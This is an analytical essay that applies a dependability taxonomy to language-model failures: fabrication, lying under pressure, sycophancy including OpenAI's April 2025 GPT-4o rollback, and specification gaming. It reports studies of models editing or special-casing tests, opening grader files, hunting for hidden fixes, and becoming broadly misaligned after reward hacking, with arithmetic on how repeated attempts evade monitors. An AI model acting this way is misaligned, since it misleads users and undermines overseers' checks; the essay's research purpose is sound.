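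The harm a fabrication does depends on its subject. Li and colleagues recount a case in which ChatGPT falsely listed an American law professor among scholars who had sexually harassed someone, and cited a Washington Post report that didn't exist.

An abstention is usually a signaled failure. When Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Batson, the user didn't get the requested title but knew to look elsewhere. But if a question has no answer, or the user says "answer only if you know", an honest "I don't know" is correct service. A model may also decline a question it would have answered correctly. This resembles a false alarm, but it is worse for the user than a mistaken warning attached to a good answer, because the user doesn't get the answer at all.

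Some answers give a warning and then fabricate. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that no code could satisfy, or that relied on things that don't exist. Of the hallucinations, 66% were confident fabrications. Among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, 29% of hallucinations came with a hedge, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. A hedged fabrication is a signaled content failure if the warning is clear enough for the user to act on. In the same tests, two MiniMax models sometimes used their whole output allowance on reasoning and never answered. The benchmark counts these cases in its hallucination results, but the service had halted, and a fabrication check wouldn't fix that.

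### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday, guesses September 30, and happens to be right. A user who only wanted the date has received correct service. The model's state still contained an error, because the model treated a guess as a known answer, but the error did not lead to a failure, just as when numZero is run on [4, 6, 0].

The answer is also a fabrication, because the model had no basis for it. Fabrication and content failure therefore overlap but are not the same. If the user had written "answer only if you know", the lucky answer would be a failure, because the user would have asked for more than a correct date.

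Right-or-wrong tests hide these errors when the guess is correct. If a model knows 600 answers in a four-option test of 1,000 questions and guesses the other 400 at random, it should get about 100 of the guesses right and score about 70%. The test would record about 300 failures, although the model guessed 400 times.

Repeating the question can expose some fabrications. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The two-answer protection relies on such disagreement, so it doesn't catch a false answer that the model gives consistently.

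### Knowing falsehoods

A model can also state something false while representing the truth internally. The MASK benchmark tests for this by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Each of its 1,500 examples includes a factual proposition and a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it, such as a request for a misleading press statement. The testers also ask about the fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the question has a yes-or-no answer. If the neutral answers are consistent, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief and counts a contradictory statement under pressure as a lie.

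Among ten prominent models from early 2025 or before, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs but not to be more honest. This finding may stay relevant longer than the individual scores, since the models tested are now old.

For the reader, a lie and an ignorant fabrication are both unsignaled content failures, but the errors behind them differ. An ignorant model lacks the fact or misjudges whether it has it, whereas a lying model has the fact but errs in choosing what to say. A search tool may help with ignorance, but it won't stop a model from misreporting the results. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses MASK to test a method for making models more honest, describes a kind of pressure called "doubling down", in which a model must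 decide whether to repeat its own earlier falsehood. If the student asked whether Karpathy really wrote the paper, and the model then represented the right authors but still said yes, its first answer would be a fabrication from ignorance and its second a lie.

MASK infers beliefs from answers, not activations. Its automated judging also agreed with human labels only 86.4% of the time in a 150-example check. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examines the internal state of Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, and finds cases where the correct person or thing ranks highly there but the answer follows a false association in the prompt. This need not involve any intention to deceive, so "knowing" may be too strong a word for some of these falsehoods, but the model had the right information and didn't use it in its answer.

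### How often current models fabricate

The best comparison of leading models in 2026 comes from the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues. The first three columns of figures below show the results with no instruction about abstaining. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the scores the researchers report with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong with the two-answer protection |
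|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to similar shares of all the questions. But Opus abstained on a third of the questions, and about 45% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 28% for Gemini. A "fabrication rate" could mean wrong answers as a share of all questions or as a share of answers given.

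These rates are much higher than most users would see, because the questions are obscure, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A wrong answer also isn't always a fabrication, since a model may have learned a false fact from its training data. The models ran on their default settings, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. All four date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

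Smaller open models do worse on a different test. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of Swiss models, gives results for short factual questions about real people and things from the HalluLens benchmark. Models with 8 billion parameters hallucinated on about 72% of the questions, and models with 70 billion on 54% to 60%. The later stages of training made the new models much more likely to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, but did not reduce fabrication about real entities.

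A model's fabrication rate depends on how often it abstains as well as on what it knows. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on almost 59%, because Llama abstained far more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions in the same benchmark, which avoided many fabrications but left users with many signaled failures.

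## Sycophancy

A model may answer 18 − 12 correctly when asked directly, but say 5 when the user claims that the answer is 5. The wrong answer is sycophantic only if the user's claim caused it, and the reply alone doesn't establish that, because a model that is bad at subtraction could also say 5. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses arithmetic problems like this one and covers only questions that the model gets right when the user offers no opinion.

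People use the word "sycophancy" for all three links of the chain, and each use points to a different remedy.

| What "sycophancy" refers to | Link | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned tendency to go along with users | Fault | Change the rewards and retrain | Only the model's developer can do it |
| The user's opinion displacing the model's own assessment | Error | Remove the opinion from the question, or monitor the activations | The opinion may contain useful information |
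| The agreeable answer | Failure | Have someone who hasn't seen the user's opinion check the answer | The checker needs a standard for a good answer |

Suppose a customer of the travel company writes, "I think I have 30 days to cancel. Is that right?" The company can't retrain the model, but its software could send the model only the question of how long she has to cancel. This would stop her belief from swaying the answer. It would also remove a useful clue if she believes it because an employee promised her 30 days.

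The error can be harmless, as in a lucky guess. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model agrees only because the user said so, the answer is still correct.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

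OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on May 2 with much more detail. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, found the first explanation thin and compared the second to a good outage postmortem, but for a "personality bug".

OpenAI trains each update with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes intended to better use memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

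The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly look for it and none of the pre-release evaluations measured it. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and launched the update.

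The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

| Step | Label | Why someone might dispute it |
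|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds the thumbs signal and combines it with other changes | Fault in the training pipeline | No single change looked bad, and OpenAI says only that each may have contributed |
| Training produces the new weights | Failure of the pipeline, and a dormant fault in the model | Training may have raised the combined score exactly as its programmers intended |
| The tests pass | Latent error in the release process | The testers noticed something, so the error was not entirely undetected |
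| OpenAI launches the update | Failure of the release process | The decision fitted most of the evidence available at the time |
| A user describes a rash plan | Activation of the fault, then an error in the model | Neither account describes the model's internal state, so the error is an inference |
| ChatGPT applauds the plan | Unsignaled content failure | The user may be delighted |
| Engineers change the system prompt | Fault tolerance | The tendency stays in the weights, and the new instructions may not always suppress it |
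| Engineers restore the old version | Return to correct service | The old version may also have been sycophantic, though less so |

The first label is the most uncertain. Anthropic's engineers could run the faulty operation in their serving software and see that it lost the best token. To test OpenAI's explanation in a similar way, someone would have to retrain the update without the thumbs signal, and then without each of the other changes. OpenAI doesn't report having done this, so its explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

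The third-to-last label depends on who judges whether the service is correct. OpenAI had some basis for calling the answers failures, since its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. But the trial with real users was a poor check because a flattering answer could count as a success, so its coverage for this kind of error may have been close to zero.

Restoring the old version removed the bad weights from service but did not change the training procedure, which could have produced them again. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, block launches over behavior problems even when the metrics look good, and sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first.

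### Where the user's opinion takes over

Researchers can examine the missing step, the error inside the model, in smaller models with public weights. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models of similar size on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Each model received every question in a plain version and in one that began with a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B".

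With the opinion present, the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates somewhat overstate sycophancy, because a model guessing at random among four options would pick the user's answer 25% of the time, and a model that doesn't know the answer has some reason to take a hint. But whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made surprisingly little difference, at most 4.4 percentage points for any model. Attributing the opinion to a third person ("they believe") instead of the user lowered agreement by 13.6 points on average.

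A model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give if it stopped at any one of them. Wang, Li and colleagues did this at every layer and rescaled the results:

**decision score of an option = (its score − lowest option's score) ÷ (highest option's score − lowest option's score)**

An option scores 1 at a layer if the model favors it most there and 0 if the model favors it least. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the plain and opinion versions looked alike for the first 10 layers and separated at around layers 16 to 19. The model came to favor the correct answer in the plain version, but in the opinion version it moved toward the user's answer and never strongly favored the correct one.

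The researchers also copied the model's internal state from one version into the other. Copying from the plain version reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. However, they copied the state at layer 32, where it nearly determines the answer, so changing it would change the answer regardless of where the sycophancy began. The layer-by-layer scores are better evidence of where it began.

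A model that agrees with a user's false claim might have lost track of the truth, or it might have detected the error and agreed anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues for the second explanation. Pandey studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in 12 open models. The heads were ranked once by how strongly they responded to the difference between true and false statements, and once by how strongly they responded to whether a user's stated belief was right or wrong. Depending on the model, the two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads.

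When Pandey disabled the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the model's sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging isolated facts hardly changed, going from 69% to 70%. The shared heads seem to help the model resist a mistaken user. Disabling them in the largest models had no such clear effect, perhaps because other components can perform the same function.

The two studies are compatible, because a model could register that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false without ever favoring "Canberra" as its answer. So an engineer who wants to detect sycophancy should look for the signal that the user is wrong, since a preference for the right answer may never appear. Pandey doesn't consider the signal accurate enough for a deployed monitor.

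Retraining can change the behavior without removing this machinery. Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3 70B models share pretrained weights but were trained differently afterward. Sycophancy fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, yet 51 of the newer model's 72 top heads were shared between the two tasks, compared with 57 in the older one. Pandey suggests that such a model could become sycophantic again under prompts that restore the old path to agreement. If so, the retraining removed most of the failures Pandey's test could find but may have left part of the fault dormant.

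### One fault or several?

If one mechanism produces both flattery and agreement with false claims, a single repair might stop both. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether the mechanism is shared by separating three behaviors: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. For each behavior, they averaged the model's activations when the behavior was present and when it was absent. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations as it ran, a technique called steering.

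In Qwen3-30B, steering toward false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across the layers, while the other behavior it affected most changed by 1.0 point. Steering toward praise changed praise by 9.3 points and another behavior by 0.4. Steering was less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where praise changed by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9.

The case for separating praise from agreement is fairly strong, although Vennemeyer and colleagues wrote the praise into the training examples themselves and had no natural test for it. The case for separating genuine from sycophantic agreement is weaker, because they call agreement "genuine" whenever the user's claim is true, even if the model agreed only to please. The difference they found may therefore be partly a difference between true and false statements, which models are already known to represent.

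*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving in on a fact with giving in on a matter of opinion. In each conversation, the model first corrected the user or stayed neutral, and the user then pushed back. The researchers trained simple detectors on the model's activations for one kind of sycophancy and tested them on the other. In the table, 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance.

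| Detector trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

A detector for one kind of sycophancy, on facts or on opinions, works well on the other in Gemma but poorly in Llama. Steering Llama therefore works better with a separate adjustment for each kind, which reduced sycophancy to 9% on facts and 7% on opinions before the answers deteriorated too much. A single combined adjustment reduced it to 11% and 14%.

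So the number of mechanisms depends on the model and on which behaviors one compares. But these experiments all measure activations, where errors occur, and one fault can cause several distinct errors. A reward for pleasing users could teach a model to praise them, accept their false claims and endorse their opinions, each through a different mechanism. OpenAI's developers could reasonably treat the thumbs signal as one fault, while an engineer who can only steer the finished model has to deal with several. For either of them, finding that a model agrees with false claims less often is not evidence that it flatters people less.

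### Two users, two agreeable answers

Sycophancy is hard to notice because the person who receives the answer usually sees nothing wrong with it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives an example based on a post from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A 15-year-old got angry with their mother for going to a sports bar without making dinner first. In a second version, told from the mother's side, she asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night out with coworkers without making dinner for her child and a cousin. The model told each of them that they were not at fault.

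If the model had explained its answers, the teenager might have read that children are entitled to expect dinner, and the mother that a 15-year-old can make a sandwich. Either explanation would look sensible to someone who read only that one.

The two verdicts don't necessarily contradict each other, because the same person could think both that the mother was free to go out and that the teenager had reason to be annoyed. An evaluator can test for a contradiction by telling the model to divide all the blame between the two people. If the model gives the teenager 20% when the teenager asks, it should give the mother 80% when she asks. If it gives her 30%, the shares add up to only 50%, so at least one answer is wrong. The evaluator needs to see both answers to detect this error, but doesn't need to decide who was to blame.

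This partly resembles what the 2004 taxonomy calls an inconsistent failure, since the mother and the teenager received different service and one of the verdicts may have been fair. But the taxonomy describes several users of one service, such as computers that should all receive the same sensor reading and can compare what they received. The mother and the teenager asked separate questions, and each left out details that the other included. A careful adviser might answer them differently for that reason alone. The two verdicts can be compared fairly only if both versions contain the same facts.

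Klem and Peters ran 1,000 such pairs on recent versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, through both the consumer apps and the programming interfaces that developers use. DeepSeek told both sides they were not at fault in 43% of pairs in its app, but in 82.3% through its programming interface. On the other measures, such as validating users who were in the wrong or softening criticism of them, the apps were generally more sycophantic, with odds up to 7.6 times as high. Apps add their own instructions and other features to the model, so the choice of system boundary affects the result. A review they cite found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies had tested models mainly through programming interfaces, which few ordinary users see.

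A high score on the paired test doesn't always mean sycophancy. A model that excuses everybody would score 100%, even if it paid no attention to who was asking. An evaluator could check by having a stranger describe the same conflict. If the model still excuses both people, it is lenient rather than sycophantic, because a sycophantic model excuses only the person asking.

### When the user likes the answer

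Some people would say that the mother got what she wanted, and that adapting to a user is correct service. This is partly right, because people ask for encouragement as well as judgment, and they would tire of a friend who judged every complaint. In its first account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that no single default could suit all its users, and promised them more control, including a choice of personalities.

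But models are much more sycophantic than people. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with human advisers on 3,027 personal questions. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for the humans, and accepted the question's assumptions in 90%, compared with 60%. When a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models excused the writer in 42% of cases. For example, one writer had left bags of trash hanging from a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

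These answers can't be checked against an agreed standard the way a sum can. The forum's verdicts reflect the norms of its members, and validation can be appropriate. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, that tested whether the answers did any harm. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that did one or the other.

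Participants in the imagined conflicts who got an endorsing reply rated themselves 62% and 43% more "in the right" than those who got a critical one, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were smaller in the real conflicts, at 25% for feeling in the right and 10% for willingness to repair. Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back for similar advice.

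These experiments had no neutral condition, so criticism rather than flattery may explain part of the difference. In the real conflicts, nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because many outsiders had already judged them.

Two further findings help settle when adapting is a failure. Making replies warm rather than neutral had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A model can therefore be kind without endorsing what someone did. Participants also often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They believed they had received an impartial assessment, so their satisfaction rested partly on a mistake about the service.

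If the mother asks for a pep talk, a one-sided answer is correct service. If she asks whether she was wrong, the model can use gentler words with her than with someone else, but it fails if it changes the verdict to please her. Many people don't make clear which they want, and in those cases it will remain disputable whether a one-sided answer is a failure.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people come to regret the advice. But participants in the experiments were more willing to return to the model that flattered them, so a reward based on whether users come back could produce the same fault again. The experiments measured only participants' intentions after a single session, and those might change after months of flattery.

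## Specification gaming

Suppose the shop's owner asks a coding agent to repair numZero and tells it to "make the tests pass". One test requires the answer 1 for [0, 4, 6]. The agent could fix the fault by starting the loop at position 0. It could also edit the test to expect 0, or add a line that returns 1 whenever the list is exactly [0, 4, 6]. Either of these last two changes would make the test pass, but numZero would still return 0 for the next morning's stock list, [0, 7, 2], which contains one zero.

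| What the agent did | Do the tests pass? | Answer for [0, 7, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Started the loop at position 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Edited the test | Yes | 0 |
| Special-cased the test | Yes | 0 |

The agent met the written objective in every row, but in the last two it failed to perform the function, which is to count the zeros. The failure is hard to notice because the owner gets a report that all the tests pass. It also leaves a development fault in the stock program, and this fault stays dormant until the first product on the list sells out.

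### How much of the blame belongs to the grader

Avižienis and colleagues would say that an instruction that describes the function badly contains a specification fault. The owner is partly responsible for not writing a better instruction or more tests. But a human programmer would have known what the owner wanted, and a capable model could probably have worked it out too. The loose instruction created an opportunity, and the agent's tendency to take such opportunities was a vulnerability.

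Sometimes the objective has no fault. In 2022 Rohin Shah and co-authors at DeepMind described goal misgeneralization, in which a model trained on a correct objective learns a different one that happened to match it during training. Suppose a developer trains an agent on program-repair jobs in which every test is correct, and rewards only genuine repairs. The agent might still learn to satisfy tests rather than to make programs work. If so, when it later encounters a mistaken test, it will change correct code to pass it. The training grader had no fault, so changing it wouldn't help. The developer would need to add jobs with mistaken tests to the training.

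A special-cased function looks the same however the agent acquired the habit. To tell the causes apart, an investigator has to know the instruction and what the training rewarded. Researchers can control the instruction quite easily.

### Tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests so that no correct solution could pass. In one version, they altered a single expected answer, so that a test might require a prime-checking function to reject 7. In another, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the task description when it conflicted with the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating, and the ideal score is zero.

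GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software projects when one test's expected answer was altered, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one altered answer. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that detected the tests.

The wording of the instruction strongly affected how often the models cheated. The researchers tried four versions on puzzles with contradictory tests, and all four prohibited editing the tests. The loosest required the model to follow the description and pass every test, which was impossible, so the high cheating rates it produced are hard to interpret. But a second version didn't require passing every test, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. When the strictest version required the models to stop and explain if a test was wrong, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's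 to 33%.

For GPT-5 on the puzzles, then, most of the trouble came from an omission that a better instruction could fix. An omission doesn't explain its 54% cheating rate on the larger projects, because those instructions were already strict. An agent that cheats after being told not to violates the written specification as well as the intended function, so at least part of the fault is in the model.

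Zhong and colleagues also let the models hand a task back to a human. This reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger contradictory projects from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. A model that hands back an impossible task gives the user a warning instead of code that only appears to work. Language models that read the transcripts afterwards detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the larger projects, where cheating was most common.

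### Rates in 2026

Newer models cheat at similar or higher rates on the same kind of test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four of them on impossible tasks from ImpossibleBench, and each cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks.

Their own benchmark instead measures how often agents open files containing the reference solution and the grader's tests. They took 89 computing tasks and put a folder with these files where the agent could find it. Monitoring software recorded whenever an agent opened them, so nobody had to judge its motives from a transcript. Each model attempted every task under five instructions. The table shows the share of runs in which each model opened the files.

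| Model | No warning | Warned of a possible vulnerability | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

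The first column probably overstates the problem. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't prohibit reading them, and a programmer who found a reference solution might reasonably look at it. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the grader's file and offered to start again without it, which makes this a signaled failure, if it was a failure at all.

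The second column is closer to ordinary practice, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but usually doesn't know which shortcuts exist. Four of the models opened the files about half as often after this warning, while Gemini opened them more often. Specific prohibitions worked much better, though in one run GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could still run the prohibited files because the instruction only mentioned reading them.

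Other benchmarks give very different figures. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cheating rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. A prompt about valid methods reduced cheating by only about 6 percentage points. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two benchmarks offer different opportunities to cheat and count different things as cheating, so the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 seems unlikely to come from the small version change alone.

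Even the ranking of models changes between the two kinds of test. Among the four models that Roth and colleagues tested both ways, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on the impossible tasks. A single "reward hacking rate" therefore means little, and a developer who wants to know how a model will behave needs a test that resembles the intended work. Several of the companies have released newer models since these tests.

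### When there is nothing to find

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of local programming bugs, because models can reason about how people evaluate them. If the grader were the only fault, fixing every flaw in it should stop reward hacking.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 repair tasks from three large software projects, with three attempts at each. Gui blocked the network and removed every later version of the code, so the real repair was nowhere on the machine. Nearly every model searched for it anyway. Typically a model first tried to solve the problem, then looked for later versions in the project's history, then in the storage underneath that history, and finally across the rest of the machine. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only recorded search was one that the task reasonably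 required.

None of these attempts succeeded, and some may have been innocent. A programmer might look through a machine's installed software for ordinary reasons, and the agents could only read files, which may have made them more likely to look around. But some of the written reasoning is hard to excuse. One model wrote that it seemed to be in a benchmark and that the repair might still be stored somewhere.

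Gui found more cheating on harder tasks, as did Roth's team, but they disagree about when it starts. Gui says models turn to cheating after honest work stalls, whereas in the planted-folder test by Roth's team, half of the first violations came in the first quarter of a run. Perhaps an agent takes a visible shortcut as soon as it finds one, but searches for a hidden one only when stuck.

Gui believes that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers, but didn't train any models to check. The closest evidence comes from a 2026 paper by Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compares four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results such as passing tests. The models gamed their specifications between 32% and 170% more often after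 this stage. The average increase was about 300% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere.

Another setting could easily arise at the travel company. A customer service agent has to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers measured how much more often the agent left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. An agent that does this raises its average rating without improving its service, and its managers may never learn why the rating went up.

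Part of the increase may come from greater skill, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Still, the comparison suggests that something in this stage of training makes gaming more common, even on tasks unlike the training tasks.

### From a bad grader to a bad model

If a grader accepts special-cased answers during training, the chain runs twice.

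| | During training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training pipeline | Finished model |
| Fault | A grader that accepts special-cased answers | Weights that favor such shortcuts |
| Activation | The model tries a shortcut | A difficult task, or one that resembles the training |
| Error | A high score for a wrong solution | A plan to pass the check without doing the work |
| Failure | The pipeline delivers bad weights | The user gets code that passes its tests but doesn't work |

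The failure in use can also look nothing like the cheating in training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes the results: the models went on to sabotage safety research, pretend to share their developers' aims and reason about harmful goals. No grader had rewarded any of this behavior. The training had a specification fault, and the models generalized badly from what they learned, so specification gaming and misgeneralization can belong to the same chain.

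MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a surprisingly simple remedy, which was to tell the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it didn't become misaligned more broadly. This remedy changes the specification to match the grader, whereas developers would normally fix the grader. Plausibly, a model learns to disobey more generally when it cheats against instructions, but not when it has permission.

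Jose and Stastny reproduced both results at Redwood Research, a safety research group, with Llama 3.3 70B. They rewarded it for passing incorrect tests on 103 programming problems, told it about the available cheats, and ran the training five times per condition. They then scored the finished models on ten measures of misalignment. In one, a trading assistant could gain more influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law.

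Misalignment rose at about the time the models learned to cheat. It stayed low in runs where they never learned to, and in runs that trained on a version with the loopholes closed. The result with the loopholes closed is the best evidence that the grader was a fault, because removing the suspected cause made the later failures rarer. Models trained with permission to cheat scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated.

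The researchers also tried giving the model this permission in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. Afterwards the model defended that view, even in debate. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't read the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A developer who had only asked the model for its opinion would have thought the repair had worked.

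A British government team got less consistent results when it trained four open models from two families (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to use them, but only some became clearly more misaligned, and much of the increase came from one or two tests. In one run, a small model framed the colleague 65% of the time but rarely misbehaved on the other measures. Permission to cheat had no clear benefit, although the team tried each wording in only one run of one model. Reward hacking can therefore lead to misalignment but doesn't always, and nobody yet knows which details of the training determine whether it does.

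The remedy may also hide some of the fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of bad behavior, with instructions that presented it as acceptable. The models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instructions, even if the prompt had the opposite meaning. Diluting the bad examples had a similar effect. After training on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

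In dependability terms, such a fault is dormant, and a test that never mentions fish won't activate it. These models learned from written examples, not from rewards. Misbehavior was less common but still occurred when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, as they would in reinforcement learning.

### A strategy that nobody wrote

Avižienis and colleagues sort faults partly by objective (malicious or not) and intent (deliberate or not). Both criteria describe the humans who build, operate or attack a system. When an agent searches for a way around its tests, no human chose that strategy. But "accident" doesn't describe it well either, because the agent tries another route when the first fails. The 2004 paper briefly anticipates this kind of difficulty, warning of unexpected challenges and mentioning HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

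The taxonomy allows a system to be an intruder only in relation to another system. Roth and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Hugging Face could classify this as an intrusion attempt from outside, but OpenAI could not, because the strategy arose within its own system.

A later scheme, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), has the same gap. It counts a failure as intentional only if an adversary is trying to subvert the system, so it lists reward hacking as unintentional, next to problems such as blurry images. That is correct about the developers' intentions, but it groups a model that works around a check with one that misreads a blurry image.

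An analyst could classify the strategy as a development fault, since it comes from weights that the developers produced by mistake. This classification keeps the responsibility with people who can change the training, and it has some experimental support. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a learned precursor that researchers can measure in saved versions of a model about 40 training steps before the model starts to cheat. The precursor also rose about 45 steps before misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. Many things rise during training, so the correlation alone proves little, but the order suggests that a fault can be present and measurable before it does harm.

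However, the weights contain a tendency, not a particular plan. The plan to search the project's history appears during one run, in the activations and the context, and may never occur again. It is an error by definition, because it is part of the system's state and may lead to a failure. Distinguishing the plan from the tendency is useful in practice, because a monitor can look for a plan during a run, whereas only retraining can change the tendency.

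The remaining possibility is to add a new class for strategies that a system computes itself. The best argument for one is that an engineer who measured a monitor's coverage on ordinary mistakes would badly overestimate its protection against such strategies. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of a certain kind of error. If the errors are ordinary mistakes, one in ten gets through. But if an agent responds to each blocked attempt by trying another route, and the monitor has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

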